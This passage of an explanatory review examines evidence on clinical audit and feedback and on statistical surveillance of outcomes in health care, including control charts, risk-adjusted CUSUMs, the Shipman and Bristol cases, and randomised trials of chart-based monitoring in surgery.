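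Interventions with the same label can also differ greatly. *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions* (Sykes, Rosenberg-Yunger and colleagues, 2024) examined the 104 trials in the Cochrane review that included facilitation. Facilitation lasted 15 minutes in one trial and 30 hours in another, and the number of sessions ranged from 1 to 42. Some facilitators taught recipients how to read the data, while others changed equipment or record systems. A hospital that learns facilitation helps would therefore still know little about what kind to provide or how much.

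Head-to-head trials avoid much of this trouble because they randomly assign recipients to different versions of feedback, so the version is the only systematic difference between the groups. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* found only five such comparisons among the 85 trials that reviewers had collected by 2005. There are more now, and Cochrane concludes from them that feedback works better when it compares recipients with their peers than when it gives no comparison. Feedback also works better if its design helps recipients identify the most important clinical problems and act on them.

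The result on peer comparison supports Brown and colleagues, who expected it to help, over Kluger and DeNisi. However, it is an average, which could hide harm on difficult decisions. In the meta-regression, comparison with top performers worked better than comparison with the average, which fits the Ontario doctors who were content to be near the average.

Some head-to-head trials change too many things at once to show which one mattered. In one that Ivers and Foy describe, researchers assigned eight rural hospitals in Kenya to more or less intensive support for the care of sick children. All eight received guidelines, training and feedback. The less intensively supported hospitals received feedback in writing, while the others received it face to face, along with supervision and a local facilitator. After 18 months, 67.2% of children with severe dehydration received an adequate prescription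 of fluids in the intensively supported hospitals, compared with 40.6% in the others. For the correct starting dose of quinine, a malaria drug, the figures were 91.9% and 66.7%. These large differences suggest that written feedback leaves considerable room for improvement. But with only eight hospitals, one unusually good or bad one could have changed the result considerably. It's also unclear whether the face-to-face feedback, the supervision or the facilitator made the difference.

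### A toolbox for intensive care

A Dutch trial came closer to changing only one thing. Action plans had looked promising in the 2012 Cochrane review, but some later trials failed to reproduce the benefit. *Facilitating action planning within audit and feedback interventions* (Gude, Roos-Blom and colleagues, 2019) argues that the review's finding was unreliable because it came from comparing different trials. The finding also did not show how an action plan should work.

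The Dutch researchers randomly assigned 21 intensive care units to two versions of a dashboard on how well staff managed patients' pain. It showed, for example, how often nurses measured pain in each shift, and whether they measured it again within an hour if the score was too high. Both versions included a blank action plan, but ten units also received a "toolbox", a list of likely obstacles with suggested actions and, for some of these, materials to download.

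After six months, overall performance had risen by 14.8 percentage points in the units with the toolbox and by 4.8 points in the units without it. The p-value for the difference was 0.049, meaning that if the toolbox had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. This is just below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

However, the units with the toolbox started lower, with a median performance of 62.5% compared with 70.2% in the units without it. Adding the gains to these baselines gives roughly 77% with the toolbox and 75% without it after six months. The toolbox may have helped the weaker units catch up, but they also had more room to improve and might have gained more even without it.

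The published confidence intervals make the result look more certain than it is. They run from 14.0 to 15.5 points for one group and from 4.2 to 5.5 for the other, and if they were correct, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the 10-point gap. But they probably treat the 25,141 admissions as independent, ignoring clustering within the 21 units. The p-value of 0.049 is a better guide to the strength of the evidence.

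Gude and colleagues also studied the units' plans, and their findings support the idea that the toolbox made a difference. Units with the toolbox planned a median of eight actions to change care, compared with five in units without it. Checking the data or exploring possible solutions made up 16% of planned actions with the toolbox and 35% without it. But both groups completed only about 60% of the actions they planned, and each action took about two months. The median number completed was four with the toolbox and three without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

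The toolbox was therefore better at giving people ideas than at getting those ideas carried out. All the units reported obstacles such as competing priorities and cost, which a list of suggestions does not remove. The toolbox suggested giving nurses more freedom to prescribe pain medicine, but no unit planned to do this. Researchers also phoned every unit every four to six weeks and encouraged staff to keep their plans up to date, so units without these calls might complete even less.

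The table compares the two kinds of evidence for the features that both have addressed.

| Feature | Comparisons across trials | Head-to-head trials |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with peers | Larger effects with top performers or a benchmark, no clear difference with the average of all peers | Better than no comparison |
| Action plans | Larger effects | A larger gain with the Dutch toolbox, but from a lower starting point; some earlier trials of action planning found no benefit |
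| Facilitation and face-to-face feedback | Larger effects | Better care in Kenya, but in only eight hospitals and with several differences at once |

### Does repeating feedback help?

Most people who design feedback assume that it should be regular. A series of letters showing the same problem is harder for a doctor to ignore than a single letter, and it also lets her see whether a change has worked. In the 2012 Cochrane review, feedback appeared more effective in trials that gave it more than once.

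The current review, with about twice as many studies, found the reverse, which Cochrane describes as "contrary to expectations". This result comes from the same kind of meta-regression as the list of helpful features above, so it has the same weakness. The reviewers compared studies whose researchers had chosen to repeat the feedback with studies whose researchers had not. They also sorted studies by whether feedback was repeated, so two letters in a year and a monthly dashboard would both count as repeated, although they make very different demands on a clinician.

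One explanation is that researchers repeat feedback when the problem is difficult. A single letter may be enough to discourage a particular X-ray, while a programme for a long-term illness needs several rounds. As an invented example, suppose that repetition always adds 2 points to the effect, raising the gain from 8 points to 10 for easy targets and from 1 to 3 for hard ones. If 80% of the single-report studies have easy targets, their average gain is 6.6 points. If only 20% of the repeated-report studies have easy targets, theirs is 4.4. Repetition would then look harmful, even though it helped with every target. The West Yorkshire trial shows that the choice of target can make this much difference, since the same quarterly reports reduced risky prescribing but did nothing for diabetes control. Adjusting for starting performance would not remove the problem, because a hard target and an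 easy one can start from the same level.

Trials of repeated feedback may also show a smaller effect because they measure it later. A trial of one letter can end a few months after the letter is sent, when recipients still remember it. A trial with several rounds usually lasts longer, and by its end the initial enthusiasm may have faded, or the comparison group may have improved for other reasons.

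The advice from the 2012 review may also have changed which programmes repeat their feedback. *Feedback of actionable individual patient prescription data to improve asthma prescribing*, a trial in 233 UK general practices, built its reports around the features the 2012 review had associated with success. It therefore sent them three times in 13 months, with new data each time. In earlier trials, repetition may have been a sign of unusual effort. As more researchers followed such advice and software made regular reports easier to produce, it may have become a sign of a large, automated programme with little personal contact. This would explain why the association changed direction between the two reviews, but nobody seems to have tested it.

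Chance is another possible explanation. The reviewers examined about nine features of feedback. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. So many features reached the threshold that chance is unlikely to explain all of them, but it could explain one. The one that contradicts both theory and the previous review is a reasonable candidate.

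It is also possible that repetition really does weaken feedback. Clinicians who get a similar report every month may stop opening it. More frequent reports also each cover fewer patients, which makes them less reliable. *Feasibility of a quality improvement project to increase adherence to evidence-based pulmonary embolism diagnosis in the emergency department* describes a plan to give doctors monthly figures on how many of their scans for blood clots in the lungs were inappropriate. Each doctor ordered between zero and six of these scans a month, so one scan could change the percentage enormously, and the organisers switched to quarterly reports.

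For example, a doctor might order four scans a month, each with a 25% chance of being inappropriate. Even if her behaviour never changed, she would get a perfect score in about 32% of months and a rate of inappropriate scans of 50% or more in about 26%. She would learn nothing from reports that vary this much, and might come to distrust later ones. If each report covered a quarter and included 12 scans, she would get a perfect score by chance only about 3% of the time.

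Trials that randomise recipients to one report or several would help to choose between these explanations, but such trials have long been scarce. None of the five head-to-head comparisons available in 2005 tested the frequency of feedback. A more recent review, *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards to optimize prescribing in general practice*, excluded one-off feedback, so it cannot compare one-off with repeated feedback. In *Best practice guidance for antibiotic audit and feedback interventions in primary care*, an expert panel recommends repeating reports with updated data but acknowledges that nobody knows the best frequency.

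Several successful programmes repeated their feedback, including the one in China that held monthly reviews. Ivers and Foy credit long-term, repeated feedback with part of the success of a French trial that gave surgeons control charts. Neither trial had a group that received the same feedback only once, so they don't show how much the repetition mattered, if at all.

There is a little evidence on how long the effect of feedback lasts. In Ontario, the results 12 months after the intervention were consistent with those at six months, so the drop in prescribing was more than a brief reaction to a new letter. That is encouraging for an agency that can't send constant reminders. But the researchers did not test the effect of stopping the letters, because they did not assign some doctors to keep receiving them and others to stop.

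The arguments for giving up regular feedback and for sending it as often as possible are therefore both weak. Ivers and Foy report the unexpected result but still recommend regular feedback, at intervals that depend on how quickly new cases accumulate. That is sensible advice for a doctor with four scans a month, whether or not repeating feedback helps. To test whether later reports help, researchers could send everyone a first report, randomly assign half the recipients to get more, and measure both groups on the same date.

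## How does outcome surveillance tell a real deterioration from chance?

Outcome surveillance means continuously tracking rates such as hospital deaths and complications to detect a change for the worse. These rates also vary by chance, so a manager who investigates every bad quarter will waste much of the effort. Instead, the people in charge set a limit in advance and investigate when a result crosses it. A tighter limit causes more false alarms, while a looser one delays the discovery of real harm. Better statistical methods can shorten the delay for a given rate of false alarms, but they can't remove the trade-off.

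### Common and special causes

Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories, developed the basic method for factories in the 1920s. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) explains his idea with signatures. One of the researchers signed his name five times under the same conditions, and no two signatures were identical. The differences have common causes, the many small influences always present when he writes. A sixth signature looks plainly different because a colleague forged it. The forgery is a special cause, something from outside the usual process.

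The two kinds of variation need different remedies. To make his signatures more alike, the researcher would have to change how he writes all of them, and he would learn nothing by asking what went wrong with the worst of the five. A special cause, however, has to be found and removed. Mohammed and colleagues describe how managers who confuse the two may blame a surgeon for bad luck, or dismiss a special cause as ordinary variation and leave a real problem alone.

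Stable results can still be poor. A hospital that has always had twice as many complications as it should will show no change from its own past, and only a comparison with other hospitals would reveal the problem.

### A control chart for complications

Shewhart's control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Suppose a hospital operates on 250 patients a quarter and 11% of them have complications. If every patient has the same risk and their outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of the quarterly rate is √(0.11 × 0.89 / 250), or about 2.0 percentage points. The chart has a central line at 11%, upper limits at about 15.0% (two standard deviations) and 16.9% (three), and lower limits at about 7.0% and 5.1%. The lower limits are there because an unusually good quarter may offer something for other hospitals to learn from, or may mean that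 some complications weren't recorded.

Suppose the true rate rises to 14%, so that seven or eight more patients have complications each quarter. The observed rate will cross the three-standard-deviation limit in only about 9% of quarters.

| Upper limit | False alarms if the true rate stays at 11% | Chance per quarter of catching a rise to 14% | Average wait to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0% | About one every 10 years | 32% | 3 quarters |
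| 16.9% | About one a century | 9% | 11 quarters |

After 11 quarters, more than 80 additional patients would have had complications. So the wider limit seems far too cautious for a single hospital, but a regulator with charts for 100 such hospitals would get about ten false alarms a year with the narrower limit and about one with the wider. Shewhart recommended three standard deviations, based partly on theory and partly on experience. Mohammed and colleagues defend that choice for health care, and worry that false alarms do particular damage where people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure.

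The chart detects large changes much more reliably. If the odds of a complication doubled, the rate would rise from 11% to about 20%, and about 87% of quarters would cross the three-deviation limit. Pooling more patients into each point also helps. If one point covered a year's 1,000 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 14.0%, so with a true rate of 14% the point would cross it about half the time. But nobody would look until the year ended. Woodall and Steiner warn in *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgery, that pooling data over time can delay detection of a change.

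Signals on charts of this kind can be hard to interpret. Cordier, Le Thien and colleagues (2024), in *A time-adjusted control chart for monitoring surgical outcome variations*, plotted deaths, intensive care stays and repeat operations after bowel surgery in 148 French hospitals over 20 quarters. They counted a signal when one point fell outside three standard deviations, or when two of three successive points fell between two and three standard deviations on the same side. They calculated that a hospital with no real change in outcomes has an 8.5% chance of at least one false signal on a 20-quarter chart. With three independent charts per hospital, that chance would be about 23%, and 19% of the hospitals actually had a signal on the standard version of the charts.

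Chance could therefore account for as many signals as Cordier and colleagues found. Some of the signals may still be real, because the charts used wider limits than the textbook ones to allow for similarities between patients in the same hospital, which should have made false signals rarer. Someone would have to investigate those hospitals to tell which signals were real. The researchers instead compared the standard charts with a version that also allowed for the season and for long-term trends. Surgeons in France do fewer planned operations in the summer holidays, and patients are sicker, so the death rate was 4.2% between July and September, compared with 3.9% over the whole year. The two versions differed on 19 of the 59 signals.

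### Adding up the evidence patient by patient

Four successive quarters at 14% could all stay inside the three-deviation limits, although together they are strong evidence that something has changed. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence that a quarterly chart would treat separately. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted it to surgery by taking each patient's risk into account. Their chart is a running total, updated after every patient:

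C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + W)

The total starts at zero. The score W depends on the outcome:

- After a bad outcome, W = log(R / (1 − p + Rp)).
- After a good outcome, W = log(1 / (1 − p + Rp)).

Here *p* is the patient's predicted risk, *R* is the odds ratio the chart is meant to detect, and the logarithm is natural. Each score compares the outcome's probability if the odds had worsened by a factor of *R* with its probability if nothing had changed.

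For a patient with a 10% risk of dying, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds (*p* = 0.1, *R* = 2) compares that risk with one of 18.2%. A death is 1.82 times as likely if care has deteriorated, so it adds the logarithm of 1.82, about 0.60, to the chart's running total. Survival is 0.91 times as likely, so it subtracts about 0.10. A little over six survivals therefore cancel out one death. If the true risk is still 10%, there are on average nine survivals for every death and the total tends to sink back towards zero, but if the odds have doubled, there are only 4.5 and the total climbs.

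A death adds more to the score when the patient's predicted risk of dying was lower. At a predicted risk of 2.5%, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. At a risk of about 54%, a death adds 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43.

The total cannot fall below zero. Without that floor, a good surgeon's long run of successes would push the total far down, and if the surgeon then got worse, many deaths would have to occur before it rose to the limit. Woodall notes in *The Use of Control Charts in Health-Care and Public-Health Surveillance* that health researchers call this problem "credit" and engineers call it "inertia".

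### False alarms against delay

Steiner and colleagues tested their chart on data from a British heart surgery centre with about 1,000 operations a year. They set the limit at 4.5. Eight deaths in a row among patients with a 10% risk would be enough to cross it. If nothing changed, the chart would produce a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or roughly every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would detect the change after an average of 215 patients, or about 11 weeks. A simpler running total of actual minus predicted deaths, set to give the same rate of false alarms, would take 485 patients.

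These figures are averages because the usual 5% significance threshold makes little sense for a test that never ends. As Woodall points out, anyone who keeps testing will eventually get a false alarm. The useful questions are how often false alarms occur and how long a real change goes unnoticed.

As the limit rises, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, while the delay in detecting a real deterioration grows roughly in proportion to the limit. If every patient has a 10% risk and the odds double, the total rises by about 0.03 per patient. Raising the limit by 1 then makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds about 33 patients to the delay. A centre that treats 1,000 patients a year would probably accept the longer delay, but for a surgeon who treats 50 a year, it would add about eight months.

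Adjusting for patients' predicted risks can do as much to prevent false alarms as the choice of limit. Steiner and colleagues also charted the results of the centre's trainee surgeons, at first without adjusting for risk. By March 1995 the trainees appeared to be doing significantly better than the centre as a whole, and the same kind of chart had flagged one experienced surgeon as significantly worse. The trainees had been getting the easy cases, and a senior surgeon took over when an operation went badly. Both signals disappeared once the charts adjusted for patients' risks.

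But risk adjustment is limited by the information it uses. The heart surgery score left out lung disease and difficult coronary arteries because surgeons judge these subjectively and could exaggerate them to make their results look better than predicted. An independent clinician therefore has to examine the deaths that triggered a signal before anyone can attribute them to poor surgery.

The CUSUM is also harder to read than a plain count, since most surgeons don't know what a total of 4.5 means. In *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) try to solve this by showing surgeons the running difference between actual and expected complications. A CUSUM runs in the background, and the software colours the stretches of the chart where it has detected a change. This design doesn't speed up detection, but surgeons might find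 the chart easier to understand, which Brown and colleagues would expect to make the feedback more effective.

### How early could an alarm have come?

Two British scandals have become the standard tests of these methods. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered patients for more than 20 years before the police arrested him in 1998. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM to old records from both cases. They concluded that the method could have raised an alarm about Bristol once the 1991 national register of heart surgery was published, and about Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared him with.

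The charts published by Mohammed and colleagues do not support their claim that control charts could have justified action in Bristol as early as 1987. Bristol was inside the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and above the upper limit only in 1991–95. Someone who had used the first chart in 1987 would have investigated a different hospital, whose death rate was above the upper limit at the time and later fell below the lower one. The estimate based on the 1991 register is more convincing, and still years earlier than 1998, when outside authorities acted.

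The 12-year range for Shipman is more troubling because both analyses covered the same murders and differed only in the data and the comparison. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes the earlier date as theoretical, since nobody had usable figures on death rates for individual family doctors. Even an alarm at the end of 1985 would have come late, because a woman Shipman killed in January 1986 was already the 65th of the 260 confirmed or probable victims identified by a public inquiry.

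The methods also look better in hindsight because the researchers already knew which doctor they were looking for when they chose the data, the comparison and the limits. A health authority in 1985 would have had to choose all three in advance, apply them to every doctor, and deal with every alarm.

To find out how many alarms there would be, researchers at Imperial College London ran CUSUMs on the death rates of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Spiegelhalter and Best report that 12 doctors crossed the limit, including Shipman. The other 11 had many patients in care homes, which probably explains their high death rates. If the same share of the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales had crossed the limit, about 320 would have come under suspicion. *Following Shipman* (2003), the full report on the project by Paul Aylin and colleagues, puts the number in the sample at 33, presumably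 with a lower limit. At that rate, the national total would be nearly 900.

A hospital can discuss a false alarm about infections openly with its staff, but a false suspicion of murder could ruin an innocent doctor. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using the charts for screening, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages. They think this is feasible if the data are good. Care homes probably explain 11 of the 12 alarms, so the most useful improvement would be to record where patients live, because no formula can adjust for that without the data.

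### Two hundred thousand charts

England's hospital regulator, then called the Healthcare Commission, began following up alerts about death rates in 2007. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes the system, which sorts patients at each of 160 hospital organisations into about 1,200 groups by diagnosis and treatment. It could therefore run nearly 200,000 CUSUMs at once. Even if each had only a 0.1% probability of being over its limit by chance, about 200 would be over it at any time. In practice the regulator merges small groups, and the system generates about 30 alerts a quarter.

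With this many charts, limits high enough to prevent every false alarm would be too high to be useful. The designers instead control the false discovery rate, the share of signals that are false. If 30 charts signal and chance accounts for three of them, the rate is 10%. The regulator found that keeping the rate below 10% usually required a threshold of about 0.1% for each chart, so it adopted 0.1%.

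Chance was probably not the main source of unhelpful alerts. Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator took up only 42 with the hospitals. Its staff first check whether an alert is likely to reflect how the hospital records its data, or differences between patients that the risk adjustment missed. A stricter threshold does little to prevent such alerts, because a coding error that affects every patient can push a hospital's results past almost any limit. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts that the regulator handled led to a hospital improvement plan. That figure only roughly indicates how many alerts were useful, since a hospital might write a plan just to satisfy the regulator, or fail to write one it needed.

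Many alerts have innocent explanations, so a hospital with a real problem can easily offer one. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital organisation in the English Midlands, had set off alerts for several conditions since mid-2007 and repeatedly blamed coding. The regulator opened an investigation in March 2008 and concluded that death rates had been too high for a sustained period, particularly among emergency patients. The charts had detected the problem months before the investigation opened, and the delay came from deciding whether the alerts were real.

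### Drugs and devices

Hospitals know how many patients they have treated, but a drug regulator that relies on voluntary reports often does not know how many people took a drug or how many had a reaction that nobody reported. Ten reports of liver failure could mean ten cases among a million users, or a hundred cases among a thousand users, with only a tenth of the cases reported. Without those numbers, the regulator cannot plot complication rates on a control chart.

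Regulators can instead look for disproportionality, where a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver injury, compared with 1% of reports about all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is 4% divided by 1%, or 4. The ratio compares shares of reports, so this does not mean that the drug makes liver injury four times as likely. A drug that causes few other complaints will have a high ratio for the reactions that are reported.

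Under-reporting distorts the ratio only when it is uneven. If doctors report one in ten of all reactions to all drugs, every count is too low by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But suppose liver injury accounts for 10 of a new drug's 1,000 reports, the same share as for other drugs, and then a newspaper links the drug to liver damage. Doctors start reporting five times as many of the liver injuries they see in its users. Liver injury now accounts for 50 of 1,040 reports, and the ratio rises from 1 to 4.8, although the drug is as safe as before. A regulator should therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to look for better data, and a low one as weak reassurance.

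A registry can supply better data because it records every patient who had a certain procedure, including those who had no complications. Researchers can then compare complication rates between devices and adjust for patients' risks, much as they do for hospitals. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (2011) applied automated sequential tests to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, and suggests that such tools could also be useful for medical products. Resnic and colleagues (2017) reported that registry surveillance flagged a vascular closure device, which seals the hole a catheter leaves in an artery.

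Voluntary reports would have been poorly suited to that task. Bleeding and artery damage can follow a catheter procedure whichever device the doctor uses, so a single case gives little reason to suspect the device. To detect an increase, someone has to count both the complications and the patients who had each device. But if doctors prefer one brand for patients with fragile arteries, that brand will have more complications even if it works just as well, and the registry can't account for this unless it records how fragile the arteries were.

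## Does detecting a deterioration lead to better outcomes?

Detecting a deterioration does not reliably lead to better outcomes. Two large randomised trials of control charts in surgery had different results. In France, surgical teams that received quarterly charts, with training and regular meetings to discuss them, had fewer deaths than teams that carried on as usual. In the United States, epidemiologists who used charts to look for rises in surgical infections started three times as many investigations, but infections did not become less common. The French programme may have succeeded because it involved the surgeons, though the trials differ in several other ways that could also explain the difference.

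### Posters and meetings in France

In the SHEWHART trial, Duclos, Chollet and colleagues randomly assigned the surgical departments of 40 French hospitals to a control-chart programme or usual care (*Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts*, 2020). The trial covered 155,362 adults who had digestive tract surgery, such as hernia repairs and bowel operations. It compared the two years before the programme (2014–15) with the two years in which 20 of the departments used it (2017–18).

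Each quarter, these departments received charts of their own patients' deaths, intensive care stays, repeat operations and severe complications, and displayed them as posters in the operating rooms. In every department, a surgeon and a colleague led meetings about the charts, kept a logbook of changes to care and were responsible for an improvement plan. The pairs attended three days of training, where they used role play to practise running the meetings. Over the two years, the average department held seven meetings of just under an hour and recorded 20 changes to care.

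The main outcome was a major adverse event, meaning any of the four outcomes on the charts. The odds of one fell by 11% relative to the comparison departments (ratio of odds ratios 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.96). This figure is the change in odds with the programme (odds ratio 0.95) divided by the change without it (1.07), both adjusted for patients' risks, so slightly more than half of the difference came from the comparison departments getting worse. Before adjustment, the share of patients with a major adverse event rose in both groups, from 10.9% to 11.1% in the departments with charts and from 11.0% to 12.0% in the others.

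The volunteer hospitals in Lazio showed a similar pattern, but random assignment makes it more likely that the French programme protected departments from pressures that both groups faced. But with only 40 departments, chance left the groups noticeably different. The departments with charts treated more emergencies, and six of them were in the Paris area, compared with one of the others. Comparing each group with its own past removes constant differences, but not the effect of anything that happened mainly in Paris in 2017.

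The programme reduced major adverse events by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.4), or one event for every 114 patients. The odds of death fell by 16% relative to the comparison group (ratio 0.84, 0.71 to 0.99), though the interval only just excludes no effect. Duclos and colleagues estimate that the programme prevented 93 deaths (2 to 183). Severe complications did not clearly change (ratio 0.96, 0.87 to 1.07). The researchers think this may be because they had to identify complications from diagnosis codes, which are less accurate than records of deaths and operations.

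The researchers contacted 134 departments and enrolled the first 40 to volunteer, so less willing departments might benefit less. Hospital staff and analysts also knew which departments had the charts. This matters little for deaths, but it could have affected the count of intensive care stays, which included only stays of at least two nights. A team that knew its figures would appear on a poster might have moved a borderline patient out a night earlier.

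The nine departments that followed the programme most closely had a larger reduction in major adverse events (0.84, 0.77 to 0.92) than the other 11 (0.93, 0.85 to 1.01). This is weaker evidence than the main result because adherence was not randomised. Departments with enough staff to hold the meetings might have improved without them.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from detecting deteriorations. The charts produced a median of only three signals per department in two years, and some of those indicated improvement. Even if one signal prompted several changes, the teams probably made many of their 20 changes without any signal. Duclos and colleagues acknowledge that the attention to quality may have improved outcomes, rather than the charts themselves. A trial could separate the two effects by giving every department the training and meetings, but only half of them the charts.

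### More investigations in the United States

The American researchers had good reason to expect charts to detect problems sooner. When they applied their charts to old records of 30 outbreaks of surgical infection, the charts signalled all 30, 29 of them before the hospitals had noticed. *Early Recognition and Response to Increases in Surgical Site Infections*, a conference presentation by Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, describes this test and the results of the trial that followed, Early 2RIS.

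The final report, Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2022), *Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections*, covers 237,704 operations in 29 community hospitals. The researchers grouped the operations into 105 units, such as heart surgery or joint replacement at one hospital. All units began with a year of ordinary infection surveillance. Then, every three months, a randomly chosen batch of units also began weekly monitoring with control charts, until all of them had it (a stepped-wedge trial).

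The infection rate was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a ratio of 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from ordinary surveillance. (An earlier abstract, Baker, Ilieş and colleagues (2021), reports 104 and 25, but the same infection rates.) The investigations prompted by charts identified 458 infections in patients whose care had departed from at least two recommended practices, compared with 120 for those prompted by ordinary surveillance.

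In the conference presentation, about 90% of the investigated infections involved at least two lapses, whichever method had prompted the investigation. Only 18% of the patients who should have received extra oxygen had received it, and staff had used an infection-prevention checklist for only 30%. These figures cover only patients who became infected, so they are weak evidence that the lapses caused the infections. If staff rarely give extra oxygen to anyone, its absence does not explain why one patient got an infection and another did not.

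### Why did the results differ?

| | SHEWHART | Early 2RIS |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Major adverse events, in about 11% of patients | Surgical infections, after fewer than 1% of operations |
| Comparison group | Usual care | Ordinary infection surveillance, with reports every six months |
| Who saw the charts | Surgical teams | Epidemiologists from the hospital network |
| Help with acting on them | Training, local champions, meetings and improvement plans | Investigations and written recommendations |

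In *Sound the alarm*, a short review of Early 2RIS, Stohs gives the low infection rate as one reason why the charts had no effect. When Anderson, Ilieş and colleagues (2020) calculated the necessary size of the trial in its protocol, they assumed 1.33 infections per 100 operations, but the actual figure was 0.82. Fewer infections make any estimate less precise, but the confidence interval still excludes a reduction of more than 6%. The trial therefore did not simply miss the 25% reduction it was designed to detect, though it could have missed a small one. A reduction of about 5% in each trial's own outcome would be compatible with both trials' results.

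A low infection rate could plausibly also mean that hospitals had already prevented the infections that were easiest to prevent. But the contrast between 11% and under 1% exaggerates how different the charts were, because the French figure combines four outcomes and every type of operation, which the teams saw on separate charts. If each department had a chart for every combination of the four outcomes and seven types of operation, the average chart would have shown about 1.3 events a quarter, close to the average American unit's figure of about 1.2 infections a quarter.

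The trials agree more closely on the outcome they share. SHEWHART counted surgical infections among severe complications, and those did not clearly fall either. Deaths and intensive care stays improved in SHEWHART, but they were not outcomes in Early 2RIS. Duclos and colleagues note that their results partly reflect how well staff rescue patients who become seriously ill after surgery. A programme could improve rescue without preventing any infections. However, if poor coding hid a real fall in French infections, the trials disagree after all.

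The comparison groups differed too. SHEWHART tested a whole programme against usual care, whereas Early 2RIS tested whether better detection adds anything for hospitals that already have surveillance. The American comparison units received reports every six months that compared their infection rates with a benchmark, and experts from the hospital network helped them with outbreaks. The reports and help may already have prompted most of the changes that the surgeons were willing to make, although investigators still found many lapses.

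The American units also had less time, on average, to benefit from the charts. The French departments all used them for two years, while the American units used them for between three months and three years, depending on when they started. The American average was about 20 months, so the shorter time is unlikely to explain much of the difference, although the last units to start had little time to investigate a signal and change anything.

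The most important difference may be who received the charts. French surgeons could see their charts on the operating room wall. In the American trial, the signals went to epidemiologists in the hospital network, who reviewed them without knowing which hospital they came from. If a signal looked important, the epidemiologists discussed it with the hospital's infection-control staff and examined the patients' records before sending any recommendations to the surgical staff.

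The American charts used limits of only one standard deviation so that they would miss few real problems, and in tests on old data 44% of their signals were false. The review spared surgeons most of those false alarms, but it also meant that they heard about a problem late and from someone outside their team. According to the conference presentation, there was a "disconnect" between finding a rise in infections and winning the support of key surgical staff.

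Hospitals usually followed only some of the recommendations they received. Baker and colleagues report in the presentation that 97 investigations ended in written recommendations. Hospitals followed all of the recommendations after 21 investigations and some after 73. A French department, by contrast, had someone on the surgical team whose job was to agree on changes with colleagues and record them. This fits the theory of Brown and colleagues, who expect feedback to work better when it comes with help and support from colleagues.

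Infections might not have fallen even if the American hospitals had done everything they were told. Nearly all of them did something, and the infection rate did not change. Anderson and colleagues also say in their protocol that most US hospitals had greatly improved their compliance with important infection-prevention practices over the previous decade, yet infection rates had not fallen. Some of the recommended practices may matter less than the guidelines suggest, or hospitals may have adopted the easy ones and left out the important ones. Surgeons' involvement is therefore a good explanation for why practice changed more in France, but a less certain one for why fewer patients died.

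### Charts for hospital boards

Hospitals also have to use control charts before anyone can act on them. NHS England, which runs the English health service, created a training programme called Making Data Count to persuade hospital boards to use them instead of comparing two months' results or colouring results red, amber and green. The sessions lasted 90 minutes for board members and three hours for the analysts who prepare the charts.

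The first evaluation was encouraging. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* (Kudrna, Bird and colleagues, 2022) compared the board papers of 20 hospitals, which were not randomly assigned to the training. After the training, hospitals that had adopted it early used control charts nine times as much as similar hospitals that had not.

A randomised trial did not confirm that the training increased hospitals' use of control charts. In *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024) assigned 16 hospitals to receive the training immediately or later, and one hospital dropped out. The share of safety and quality charts that were control charts rose by 30 percentage points in the trained hospitals and by 29 points in those still waiting. After adjustment for starting levels, the difference was 9 points, with a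 confidence interval from −34 to 52, so the result is compatible with either a large increase or a large decrease.

The hospitals on the waiting list may have learned from the others. Three of the eight used a style of icon specific to the training programme before being trained. They could have seen the charts in other boards' published papers or through NHS England's national promotion. If the idea was spreading anyway, the trial would underestimate the effect of the whole campaign, even if the training sessions themselves added little.

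Of the 33 trainees who returned a feedback form, 32 said they intended to change what they did, and all 33 believed the training would improve their hospital's performance. Schmidtke and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better. They examined 131 notes that accompanied charts in the board papers, and only about a quarter included a suggestion for what the hospital might do. So a board can receive a chart that correctly shows a deterioration but have no proposal to discuss.

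Schmidtke and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in several hospitals, the CHART Project, as evidence that control charts reduce infections. *Results of a multicentre randomised controlled trial of statistical process control charts* (Curran, Harper and colleagues, 2008) describes that trial, which tested monthly charts of infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. Infection-control nurses presented the charts to ward staff, and the researchers also tested a set of tools for diagnosing the causes of infections. Schmidtke and colleagues' one-sentence summary doesn't compare infections on these wards with those on wards without charts, so it is not a good reason to think the charts worked.

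### When bad results improve on their own

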